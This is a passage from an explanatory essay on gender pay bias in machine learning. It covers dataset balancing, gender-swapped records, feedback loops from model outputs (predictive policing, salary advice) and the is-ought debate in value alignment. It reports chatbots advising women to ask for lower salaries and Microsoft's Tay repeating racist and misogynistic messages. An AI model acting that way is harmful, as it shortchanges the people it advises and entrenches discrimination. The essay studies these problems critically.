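A better estimate of the current pay gap would still be $10,000. In Australia, the gap in total pay fell from 24.7 percent in 2014 to 20.8 percent in 2019, and at that pace it would have taken about another 27 years to close. Discarding old records helps only while a gap is closing. In the United States, the gap in weekly earnings widened slightly from 2024 to 2025, so a model trained only on 2025 figures would learn a larger gap than one trained on 2024 figures.

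### Balancing groups against outcomes

Balancing a dataset changes the pattern a model learns from it. About 600 of the invented company's 1,000 men earn more than $95,000, but only about 400 of its 1,000 women do. Suppose the company randomly deletes the records of 200 of the higher-paid men and 200 of the lower-paid women. About half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women then earn more than $95,000. A model trained on these records to predict who earns above that amount gives both sexes a probability of about 50 percent.

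Career breaks also lose their influence, because they indicate a person's sex, and in the balanced records sex no longer predicts who is above the line. Deleting the column for sex had left that influence in place.

But the company has lost a fifth of its records, and the rest are balanced only on the label it chose. The remaining men still earn about $3,650 more on average than the remaining women, because men earn more than women on each side of the line. A model trained to predict salaries from the balanced records would learn that gap. Balancing within narrow salary bands would shrink the gap further.

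Photographs are harder to balance, because a picture contains many things that nobody has labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, used the two collections in which Zhao and colleagues had measured bias amplification the year before. They deleted pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each object or activity, then trained a model to recognise the objects or activities. They then trained a second program to guess the sex of the person in each picture, using only the correct labels or only the first model's output. Random guessing would be right half the time.

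| Sex guessed correctly from | Objects, original data | Objects, balanced data | Activities, original data | Activities, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| The model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |

After balancing, the model's output still revealed information about a person's sex, although the labels revealed almost none. Wang and colleagues defined amplification as the difference between how much the output reveals and how much the labels would reveal if they contained as many errors as the output. Amplification hardly changed, going from 9.9 to 10.4 points for objects and from 20.5 to 21.6 for activities.

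Their explanation is that balancing a dataset cannot correct for unlabelled cues. Suppose men and women cook in equal numbers of pictures, but unlabelled children often appear in those pictures. The model may then learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

The experiment is good evidence that such cues remain after balancing, but weaker evidence that balancing achieves nothing. For objects, the model's output revealed about seven points less after balancing. Balancing also cut the object collection from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, which made the model less accurate. The second program received the model's output as detailed scores but the labels only as yes or no, so some of the difference may come from the more detailed format.

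Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing on a much larger scale, with more than 150 models that match images with text. They distinguish two kinds of bias in data. In simplified form,

representation bias = |target share of a group − its actual share|

association bias = |P(label | group) − P(label | everyone else)|

If 80 percent of the pictures show men and the target is 50 percent, the representation bias is 0.3. If 6 percent of the men in the pictures are managers but 2 percent of the women are, the association bias for managers is 0.04. When there are several groups and labels, each bias is the largest of the differences.

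The team's algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight between zero and one, which is the chance of keeping it. It adjusts a set of penalties as it goes through the pairs. If the pairs kept so far contain too many male managers, the penalty on male managers rises, and later pictures of them get lower weights. The algorithm is designed to bring both biases close to zero while keeping the weights as even as possible. In this dataset it could keep about 90 percent of the pairs.

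Balancing the data reduced both biases in the trained models, but in different ways. To measure representation bias, the researchers had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for thousands of random pictures, most of which gave no reason to prefer either. Using balanced data for only the last tenth of training changed the models' preference substantially. Associations between sex and occupation changed gradually as the share of training on balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. A plausible reason is that preferring "man" for a picture of a teapot reflects one general tendency, which a little training can shift, while associations with jobs depend on many separate visual cues.

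A model may associate pilots with men even if the data contain as many female pilots as male ones, because a cockpit looks like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. To deal with such hidden cues, the researchers also balanced men and women against proxies such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further in some models but made the associations with occupations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many requirements at once.

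In a final experiment, the researchers trained a newer type of model on 10 billion examples, with and without balancing. They showed each version a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which person was, for example, the nurse. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
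|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69 percent of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65 percent. Most of the stereotype therefore remained, at least for the worst occupation. The balanced data in this experiment included the proxies, which had made associations worse in the smaller models, so balancing without them might have worked better. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 percent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough, and recommend combining it with changes to the model's training or output.

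### Swapping men and women in the records

A developer can balance text without deleting sentences by adding a copy of each one with the gendered words swapped. If "the manager picked up" comes before "his" 60 times and "her" 40 times, the copies add 60 of "her" and 40 of "his". Each word then appears 100 times, so the best prediction is 50 percent for each.

In the payroll example, swapping would do no more than deleting the column for sex. Suppose the company adds a copy of every employee's record with only the sex changed. A woman who took a career break and earns $90,000 is now matched by an invented man with the same break and salary. Men and women in the enlarged dataset both average $95,000, so the column for sex no longer helps to predict pay. But the copies preserve the link between breaks and low pay, so people with a career break still average $91,430 and the others $96,920. When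 the company uses the model on its real employees, among whom more women than men have taken breaks, the gap of $2,750 returns.

Swapping the pronouns in a sentence can also leave proxies for gender in place. If a program changes "she" to "he" but keeps "supportive" or "people manager", a model can still learn to associate those words with lower pay. Similarly, wording alone changed the salary estimates in the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues. Replacing those words too would require a list of them, and some may reflect real differences between jobs.

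Gamboa and colleagues describe how language complicates writing pairs of test sentences that should differ only in a person's sex. In French, changing the sex also changes the endings of other words, so the two sentences differ more than the researchers intended. Finnish pronouns do not distinguish men from women, so researchers have to use names or words such as "man" and "woman". A developer who swaps the sex of people in training text would face the same problems.

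### Deciding what to balance

Making the proportions equal does not determine what they should be. The invented company could equalise the share of men and women above $95,000 in at least three ways.

| Records the company deletes | Share of men above $95,000 | Share of women above $95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 333 lower-paid women | 60% | 60% |
| 200 higher-paid men and 200 lower-paid women | 50% | 50% |
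| 333 higher-paid men | 40% | 40% |

All three datasets are balanced, and a model trained on any of them will treat men and women alike. But a woman's predicted chance of earning more than $95,000 is 60 percent with one dataset and 40 percent with another. Someone who thinks the company underpays women will prefer the dataset that gives 60 percent, which keeps the men's records as the standard, but nothing in the payroll favours this choice over the others.

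A developer also has to choose which associations to remove. The data may link both "father" and "manager" with men, but removing the first link would make a model less useful, while keeping the second repeats a stereotype. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues let users of their algorithm set the target shares, and they do not discuss which characteristics matter or which associations are acceptable.

Balancing the payroll therefore applies a standard of fairness that comes from the company rather than the data, here that men and women should have the same chance of high pay. That standard is easy to defend when they do the same job equally well, as the example assumes. A real employer would need evidence about the work, and an argument about how much it should be paid, before deciding which records to delete.

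## When a model's outputs shape the next round of data

If a company uses a model to set salaries, its next payroll will match the model's predictions because the company paid what the model predicted. The match can be mistaken for a successful test of the model.

Salary advice could have the same effect less directly. If a chatbot tells women to ask for less, some of them will, some employers will pay them less, and payrolls and salary surveys will record the lower pay. When a later model is trained on those records, the lower pay will count as new evidence of what women earn. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data that later models learn from. Every step is plausible, but researchers have measured only some of them.

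### A gap that stops closing

The invented company can illustrate how much a loop might matter, though the figures are not a forecast. Suppose the $10,000 gap would shrink by 10 percent a year if managers set every salary. The company now lets a model set a share s of salaries, and the model reproduces the gap in last year's records. Managers set the rest, with a gap 10 percent smaller than last year's. The new gap is

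new gap = s × old gap + (1 − s) × 0.9 × old gap

| Share of salaries set from last year's records | Gap after ten years | Years until the gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,490 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | $5,990 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | $9,040 | 69 |
| 1 | $10,000 | Never |

The model can preserve the gap without widening it. With half of salaries set this way, the gap would grow only if the gap in the model's salaries were more than 10 percent larger than last year's. The illustration may be too optimistic, because it assumes that managers ignore the model. If they look at its figures before deciding, the gap in the salaries they set will also shrink more slowly.

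If the company deletes the column for sex and the model sets every salary using career breaks alone, the pay gap falls to $2,750 in the first year, as in the earlier example, and then stays there. People who have taken a break now earn about $5,500 less, and the next model, trained on those records, repeats the difference. Career breaks had no effect on pay until the company used the model. An analyst who compared men and women with the same history of breaks would find no pay gap.

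### Police patrols and crime records

The best-known early research on feedback loops concerns software that predicts where crime will occur. One such program, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raised the predicted rate for that area, and the effect faded with time. Police went to the areas with the highest predicted rates, and any crimes they found there were added to the data.

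Lum and Isaac examined PredPol in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021). They also used public-health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they simulated patrols that found more crime wherever the program sent them, its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same places. No police force had used the predictions they studied. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year and Oakland did so in 2021.

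Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the result with a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

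If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, so the officer never learns that the neighbourhoods have the same rate. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the officer eventually goes almost only to B, although a fair division would send the officer there about 52 percent of the time.

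The cause is a form of selective labels, since the officer can discover crimes only in the neighbourhood he visits. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records from each neighbourhood in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10 percent, and over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times. He discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 percent of the records from A and 10 percent of those from B leaves nine of each, which correctly shows equal rates. In general, if p is the share of visits to A, the chances of adding a ball are

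for A: p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p)

for B: (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p

The factor p × (1 − p) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those records do not depend on where officers went, but they do not remove it. In one pair of Oakland neighbourhoods, one had an estimated 56.7 percent of the pair's drug use. When the data included only crimes that police discovered, the simulated police force ended up sending every officer there. When reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives that neighbourhood about 60 percent of officers, which is much closer to its share of drug use but still too high.

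The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. If officers overlook drug use in one neighbourhood and make arrests for it in the other, discarding records according to the number of visits will not fix the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime.

Another reason a pay loop is harder to correct is that salary advice may change what people earn. If it does, the payroll records their pay correctly, and no reweighting of those records can recover what women would have earned without the advice. Patrols, in this model, distort the record of crime but leave crime itself unchanged, so there is still a true rate to recover.

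### From a suggested figure to a salary

The audits measured how chatbots' advice differed, but not whether anyone follows it. Born and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point to decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different AI salary advice and recorded what they then asked for.

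The nearest evidence comes from Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers. Candidates had to state the salary they wanted, and firms saw it before making an initial offer. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, analysed more than 110,000 candidates. Women asked for 2.9 percent less than men with comparable résumés, and received initial offers that were 2.2 percent lower and final offers that were 1.4 percent lower. The gaps in offers disappeared once Roussille controlled for the requested salary.

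In mid-2018 the site changed its form for software engineers in San Francisco. It began pre-filling the desired salary box, which had been empty, with the median initial offer over the past 12 months to candidates with the same job title, experience and desired location. The gaps in requests, initial offers and final offers all fell to zero, mainly because women asked for more. Women did not get noticeably fewer offers as a result. Roussille compared candidates before and after the change rather than running a randomised trial, so something else could have contributed. However, the change came without warning, and the requested salary already explained the gap in offers.

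This is good evidence that a suggested figure can change how much people ask for, and that how much they ask for can change their pay. It also shows that a feedback loop can narrow a gap. The site calculated its figure from past offers, which were lower for women on average, but it showed men and women the same figure. If it had used a separate median for each sex, it would probably have suggested a lower figure to women. A chatbot that lowers its figure for a woman does something similar, although people may treat advice in a conversation differently from a number already in a form.

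A single figure can also lead people who would have asked for more to ask for less. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers told some job seekers the median of the lowest wages that people looking for the same work in their region would accept. To avoid discouraging anyone, they gave the figure only to people whose own minimum was below it.

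Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Pushing the Envelope*, ran two field experiments with more than 3,100 job seekers in the American tech sector. Brief, light encouragement to negotiate increased the number who tried and the pay they gained. A large discount on negotiation coaching did not significantly change how many tried.

Many people could receive such advice from AI. Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). About 40 percent of the messages concerned the pay for a particular role, a role at a particular company, or an occupation. A small effect on each person could therefore add up, but these figures don't show how many people act on the answers.

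The same feedback could affect other terms of a job, such as remote work and company shares, which the chatbots ranked differently for women and men. If people follow these rankings when they negotiate, later surveys of employment contracts will seem to confirm that women prefer flexibility and men prefer money. Women and men may also end up in different jobs, because client work and relocation can lead to promotion. These later steps are assumptions, and Born and colleagues say that only studies of people's behaviour over time could establish them.

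### Experiments on people's judgments

Biased outputs could also influence the people who hire and set pay. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. In countries with more gender inequality, a larger share of the pictures showed men. Men appeared in about 90 percent of the pictures in Hungary and Turkey and about half in Iceland and Finland.

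They then showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For some jobs, 90 percent of the pictures showed men, and for others, half did. Before seeing the pictures, participants mostly guessed that a person in these jobs would be a man. After seeing balanced pictures, they chose a woman as the more typical worker 58 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent after seeing mostly men. The balanced pictures also made them more likely to pick the woman when choosing between two applicants.

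The pictures of mostly men left the participants' original assumption in place without significantly strengthening it, while the balanced pictures reversed it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pictures did strengthen the assumption. Participants made imaginary hiring decisions about unfamiliar jobs right after looking at the pictures, so the effect on a manager who knows the job well may be smaller.

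Familiar jobs are affected too. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online pictures show women as younger than men, although women and men in the American workforce do not differ systematically in age. In their experiment with 459 people, searching for pictures of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. They also found that the résumés ChatGPT wrote presented women as younger and less experienced. If employers came to believe this, they would have an apparent reason to offer women less.

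In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 percent of the time. New participants then did the same task and saw the model's answer after giving each of their own. The share of "sad" answers they gave rose from 50 percent before they worked with the model to 61 percent by the last block of trials. Because they answered before they saw the model's response, they were not simply copying it.

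People's inconsistent answers gave the model little information, so it favoured the more likely option, just as the salary model turned a 60/40 split into a 100/0 split. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3 percent switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 percent. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", it labelled every group sad.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, bias rose less, to 55 percent in the last block, so people's trust in AI seems to have contributed. In a separate task, accurate software made people's judgments more accurate. People underestimated how much biased software had influenced them.

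The experiment closest to hiring used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85 percent of the time, although only about 44 percent of American financial managers are men of any race. One hundred participants looked at some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose a white man in 32 percent of trials before seeing the pictures and 38 percent afterwards. Another group, which saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, showed no such increase.

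Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last or train another model on the final participants' judgments. Their experiments therefore cover only one cycle, from people to a model and back to people.

### Text and labels written by models

A model's output can also enter the next training set directly, without changing anyone's mind. People publish text written by chatbots and pictures labelled by software, and developers collect both from the web. Google's researchers began marking the output of their translation software because they worried about training it on its own translations.

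Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this process stays stable. In each round, developers add m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then train a new model on everything collected so far. Let δ be the largest average difference between the bias in a model's output and the bias in its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, then, however many rounds follow,

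difference from the original bias ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Suppose the pay gap in a model's outputs is always within $500 of the gap in its training data, and half of the new records come from the model and half from humans. The gap in its outputs then stays within $1,000 of the original $10,000. If the model supplies four-fifths of the new records, the limit is $2,500. With no new human records, this calculation gives no limit.

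Stable outputs can still be unfair. A model that copies its data perfectly has a δ of zero, but it will reproduce a $10,000 gap in that data forever. A model that always picks the most likely answer can have a large δ.

Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. They used one of the photograph collections in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification, and looked at activities where women made up about 70 percent of the people. The first model labelled 90 percent of the people in these activities as women. After 16 rounds in which models supplied four-fifths of the new labels, the share was 97 percent. It still reached 95 percent when people supplied half of the new labels. The share labelled as men also rose in activities with mostly men.

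For text, the team used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences over 13 rounds. When the model drew words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the share of toxic completions ended where it began, at 14.5 percent. When it searched for the most likely sentence, the share fell to 11.5 percent, so a feedback loop can also reduce bias. But the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit. The researchers think the formula failed because nothing guarantees that a language model used this way stays close to its data.

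These tests are a weak guide to salary advice from current chatbots. GPT-2 is small and old, and the text experiments did not measure gender or pay. Developers also select and filter their data, and post-training can change a model's behaviour in ways the experiments did not test.

The formula also assumes that new human examples always resemble the original ones. That is reasonable for photographs, because an image-labelling program probably has little effect on which pictures people take, but it is less safe for pay. A woman might ask for $90,000 because a chatbot told her to, and her employer might agree. Her payslip would then be a genuine human record that reflects the chatbot's advice, so a developer who removed all model-written text would still keep it.

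## Whether behaviour can show what ought to be done

A payslip records what an employer paid, whether the figure came from a fair negotiation, a manager's prejudice or a chatbot's advice. In every attempt to correct the invented company's records, somebody had to decide what the pay should have been. Some philosophers think this is unavoidable, because no collection of facts about what people do can establish what they ought to do.

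### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) applied this idea to AI in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, and developed it in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019). Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Their argument has three premises:

1. Behavioural data report what people do, prefer or say.
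2. No set of such reports entails what anyone ought to do, unless somebody adds a moral premise.
3. The obvious premise to add, "machines ought to have our values", brings in people's bad behaviour along with the good.

Anyone who wants a machine to act well therefore has to supply a more specific moral premise and defend it.

The second premise goes back to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. The fact that the invented company pays women $10,000 less does not entail that women ought to earn less, or that the company treats them unfairly. To conclude that the company is unfair, we also need the factual premise that the women do the job equally well and the moral premise that people who do the same job equally well ought to earn the same.

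Kim and colleagues acknowledge a technical exception. "The company pays women less" entails "either the company pays women less or it ought to pay women less", because an either-or statement is true whenever its first half is. The conclusion contains an "ought", but it can't guide anyone, because any other moral claim could follow the "or" and the inference would still be valid.

Kim and colleagues argue against the premise that machines ought to have our values by pointing out that most people cheat a little, and that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people do not want all the values they observe in others, even for themselves. The premise is appealing partly because "our values" is ambiguous. It can mean sound ethical principles, which machines should presumably follow, or whatever people happen to want and approve of,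 which is all that we can learn from observation.

A developer could keep the bad behaviour out of the training data. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable, but point out that the machine's norms would then come from its trainers' principles rather than from observed behaviour. Their example is the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to questions about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Its scenarios leave out race, though including it might have shown that some cultures value the lives of a minority less. Kim and colleagues object that leaving race out makes the results a poor description of people's attitudes without giving the remaining preferences any ethical basis. The second part of this objection seems too harsh, since there are excellent ethical reasons to ignore race in a crash, although those reasons did not come from people's answers.

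### Imitation and anchoring

Kim and colleagues contrast two ways of giving a machine values. A mimetic system imitates what people do, prefer or say they value, while an anchored system follows principles that somebody has stated and justified. For example, a mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, and an anchored one would be honest except in well-known cases such as lying to a would-be murderer.

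Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse by imitating Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Imitation worked much better for a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. Kim and colleagues observe that these pedestrians happened to behave well, and that the same wheelchair might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. Its designers made an ethical choice when they chose whom it should copy.

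People also need facts to apply principles. One of Kim and colleagues' principles is that a person's reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because the shop leaves its watches unguarded fails this test, because if everyone did so, the shop would lock its watches up. The test comes from logic, but only evidence about shopkeepers can show that they would respond this way. Kim and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid, in which principles determine what must be true for an action to be right and data help to establish whether it is true. Similarly, no one can apply a principle of equal pay for equal work without data on who does which work and what they earn.

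Choosing the anchor is harder than this example suggests. Suppose a manager pays women less to reduce his wage bill, knowing that they will accept lower pay. If every employer did the same, women would have no better offers elsewhere and would be even more likely to accept. His reasons would still hold, so he seems to pass the test that the thief failed. Kim and colleagues' two further principles require people to maximise overall welfare and to respect each other's autonomy. Underpaying women may well violate one of these, but somebody would have to argue that it does.

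Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the argument to current methods of training chatbots. When a rater prefers one answer to another, the reason may be a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options. The recorded preference is the same in each case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of additional behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

More data can reduce uncertainty about what a rater values, but not about whether those values are right. A developer could ask the same rater again next week, or ask for reasons, and learn whether a preference was a whim or a commitment. But if the rater is deeply committed to the view that mothers should not ask for high salaries, further questions about the rater's opinions would not show whether that view is right.

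Writing the principles down does not remove the need for judgment either. Spizzirri points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless does not settle what it should do when a helpful answer would be harmful. The model still has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and it learns how to do so from examples.

### Text that condemns unequal pay

The argument may be weakest in assuming that the data record only what people do. People pay women less, but they also write that this is wrong, in laws, court judgments, newspaper columns and complaints to friends. A language model trained on such text learns moral judgments as well as conduct, and it can learn to tell them apart.

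*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put the victim in hospital, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a close relative. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. Every model nearly always answered that reporting is right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was close to the witness. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions of what people do.

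These models evidently do not treat what people commonly do as the standard for their own answers. The experiment does not show whether they learned this from text or from post-training, and a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act. The researchers see the result partly as a fault, because they worry that the models apply rigid rules and neglect the loyalty people feel towards family and friends. Someone who thinks people should report violent relatives would call the same result a success.

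Kim and colleagues would reply that "many people write that unequal pay is wrong" still only describes people. Preferring what people write about fairness to how they act is a moral choice, even if it is an easy one. People's judgments also conflict. In 1838, delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A model that learned its ethics from the delegates' recorded judgments and followed the majority would have endorsed that decision.

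But the choice may take only a few words. A model trained on thousands of arguments about pay may have learned what people mean by equal work, why job titles can mislead, and when a career break is relevant. If a developer then tells it to treat men and women alike, that instruction supplies the moral premise, and the model can work out much of what it implies. It seems that more data can help a model understand a standard of fairness, even though the data cannot determine which standard to use. The is-ought argument shows that somebody must choose the standard, but it does not show that choosing is laborious or that the training text is useless for it.

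How well a short instruction works is an empirical question. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, wrote 697 scenarios with the help of a language model, each about two people with identical qualifications but different backgrounds. They asked six models who was likely to be treated better, and separately who should be. They then calculated

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

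A model that predicts discrimination but recommends equal treatment scores close to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, so asking what should happen instead of what was likely often changed their answers in the intended way. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14. In most areas it gave answers that treated people equally to both questions, but in hiring and housing it gave them more often when asked what was likely than when asked what should happen.

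In hiring, the average across the six models was zero. This is weaker evidence against the short instruction than it appears, because the "should" question also told the model to select one candidate, so an equal answer meant disobeying. Forced to choose, all six models tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. The effect of wording is a more serious worry, since removing "should" or "likely" from a simplified version of the prompt changed a model's average by up to 0.46. Instructions to be fair had also failed to reduce bias consistently in the older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested on salaries. A short instruction can therefore be enough to state a standard but fail to make a model follow it.

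Bhargava and colleagues also had to choose a moral standard before scoring anything. They counted equal treatment as the right answer to "should" questions, but acknowledged that people who support affirmative action might want a model to favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

### Considered judgments as evidence

A deeper objection is that moral knowledge has no other starting point. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross argued that ethics takes the convictions of educated people who think carefully as its data, much as natural science relies on perceptions. John Rawls later described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit. On this view, even Kim and colleagues' anchors depend on human judgment, since few people would accept their test if it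 permitted theft.

If that is right, a huge record of moral judgments is evidence about ethics as well as about people. Kim and colleagues reply that thoughtful people disagree, that irrelevant details can sway their intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's. They add that anyone who plans to check the experts' answers against principles might as well start from the principles.

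This reply is not decisive, because perceptions also conflict and mislead, yet scientists use them by checking them against one another. But checking views against one another is different from counting how many people hold them. If 60 percent of the writers in a collection thought that mothers should accept lower pay, a model that predicted the text well would express that view about 60 percent of the time. Someone using Rawls's method would ask whether those writers also believed in equal pay for equal work, whether they had a stake in the matter, and whether they could still hold both views after noticing the conflict. The minority might be right. A model could perhaps learn to reason like this too, but its conclusion would then depend on the reasoning, and the frequencies would supply only the starting points.

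Believing in objective moral facts does not solve this problem either. Spizzirri grants that such facts might exist and that people's behaviour might partly track them, but asks how anyone would know whether a model had learned those facts rather than the biases of the people in its data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers test the moral reasoning of AI systems, describes the practical side of this problem. Researchers have well-established datasets of what people believe is right, but nothing comparable that records what each moral theory requires and how it applies to particular cases.

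### Why some models should reproduce the gap

Even though facts do not entail what ought to be, beliefs about what ought to be cannot replace them. An economist who wants to measure a pay gap needs a model that reproduces it. Roussille could show that the salaries women requested on Hired.com accounted for their lower offers only because the data contained the gaps in both requested and offered salaries. Adjusting the records so that men and women requested the same salaries would have removed the evidence for this.

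Victims of discrimination may need an accurate model more than anyone. Suppose the invented company's 1,000 women sue for a year's lost pay. A model that predicts $100,000 for men and $90,000 for women supports a claim of $10 million. A model trained on records with the sexes swapped or balanced might support no claim. Likewise, a model that always rates two candidates as equally likely to be chosen is less useful to someone who suspects an employer of discrimination.

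Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes a similar point about predictions of bad outcomes such as loan default. In an unjust society, disadvantaged people really are more likely to have some of these outcomes, so an algorithm that predicted no difference would distort the facts. Eidelson cites an argument by Kleinberg and co-authors that someone who cares about the make-up of the people selected should keep the most accurate prediction and change how they use it, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups.

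This is a good defence of accurate forecasts, if the labels measure what the forecaster wants to know. But a woman who asks for salary advice may want something other than a forecast.

### A woman asks what salary to request

A woman applying to the invented company might ask a chatbot what salary to request, without mentioning her family or her preferences. The chatbot has the payroll and evidence that men and women do this job equally well. It could answer in at least three ways.

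It could tell her to ask for $90,000, which is an accurate figure for what women there earn. If the company withdrew offers from women who asked for more, that might be the prudent request, and a good adviser would mention the risk. But the payroll contains no evidence of such a risk, and the women on Hired.com did not get noticeably fewer offers when they asked for more. The lower request could also be expensive, because percentage raises make an initial difference grow, as Born and colleagues note. With raises of 3 percent a year, someone who starts $10,000 behind is about $13,400 behind after ten raises and has lost about $115,000 over the first ten years. She also has no way of knowing that a man would have received a different answer.

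The chatbot could instead tell her what the job pays, and give a man the same figure. This removes her sex from the advice, but the chatbot still has to choose the figure. The average for all employees is $95,000, which is $5,000 less than men earn because it includes the women's low salaries. A man who asked for that average would also be asking for less than his male colleagues get. If the chatbot uses men's pay as the standard, the figure is $100,000.

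Hired.com has tried versions of this answer. Its single pre-filled figure closed the gap between men's and women's salary requests. *Sharing salary data would help close the gender gap, right?* (Coren, 2017) describes an earlier attempt, in which the site showed candidates a range of salaries for people with their skills and experience, expecting this to lead women to ask for more. Women placed themselves in the lower half of the range, and the gap grew. The two tests differed in other ways, but a single figure gives people a definite starting point instead of letting them choose a low position within a range.

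In a third answer, the chatbot could tell her that men in this job average $100,000 and women $90,000, that the women do the work equally well, and that a request for $100,000 would match what men earn. She would then know what the company is likely to offer, why she might refuse it, and what to say if the manager calls her request unusual.

The third answer is the best for a conversation, because it contains everything true in the other two and she can weigh the risks herself. But mentioning $90,000 might pull her request down, as the lower half of the range apparently did on Hired.com, so the chatbot should probably recommend $100,000 first and mention the gap afterwards. The explanation is also much harder to give outside an invented example. For a real employer, the chatbot would usually have to say that nobody knows how much of the gap comes from unequal pay for equal work.

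Each answer depends on a moral premise that the payroll does not contain. The first assumes that what women usually get is a suitable goal for a woman. The second assumes that her sex should not affect what she asks for. The third assumes this too, and also that she is entitled to know about the difference. Most people would probably accept the last two premises and reject the first, but training a model only to predict salaries does not make it favour them.

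### Compounding an earlier injustice

Suppose she takes the job at $90,000, and some years later applies to another firm, which offers every new employee their previous salary. The second firm has never underpaid anyone and its information is correct, but it offers her less than it offers a man who did the same work.

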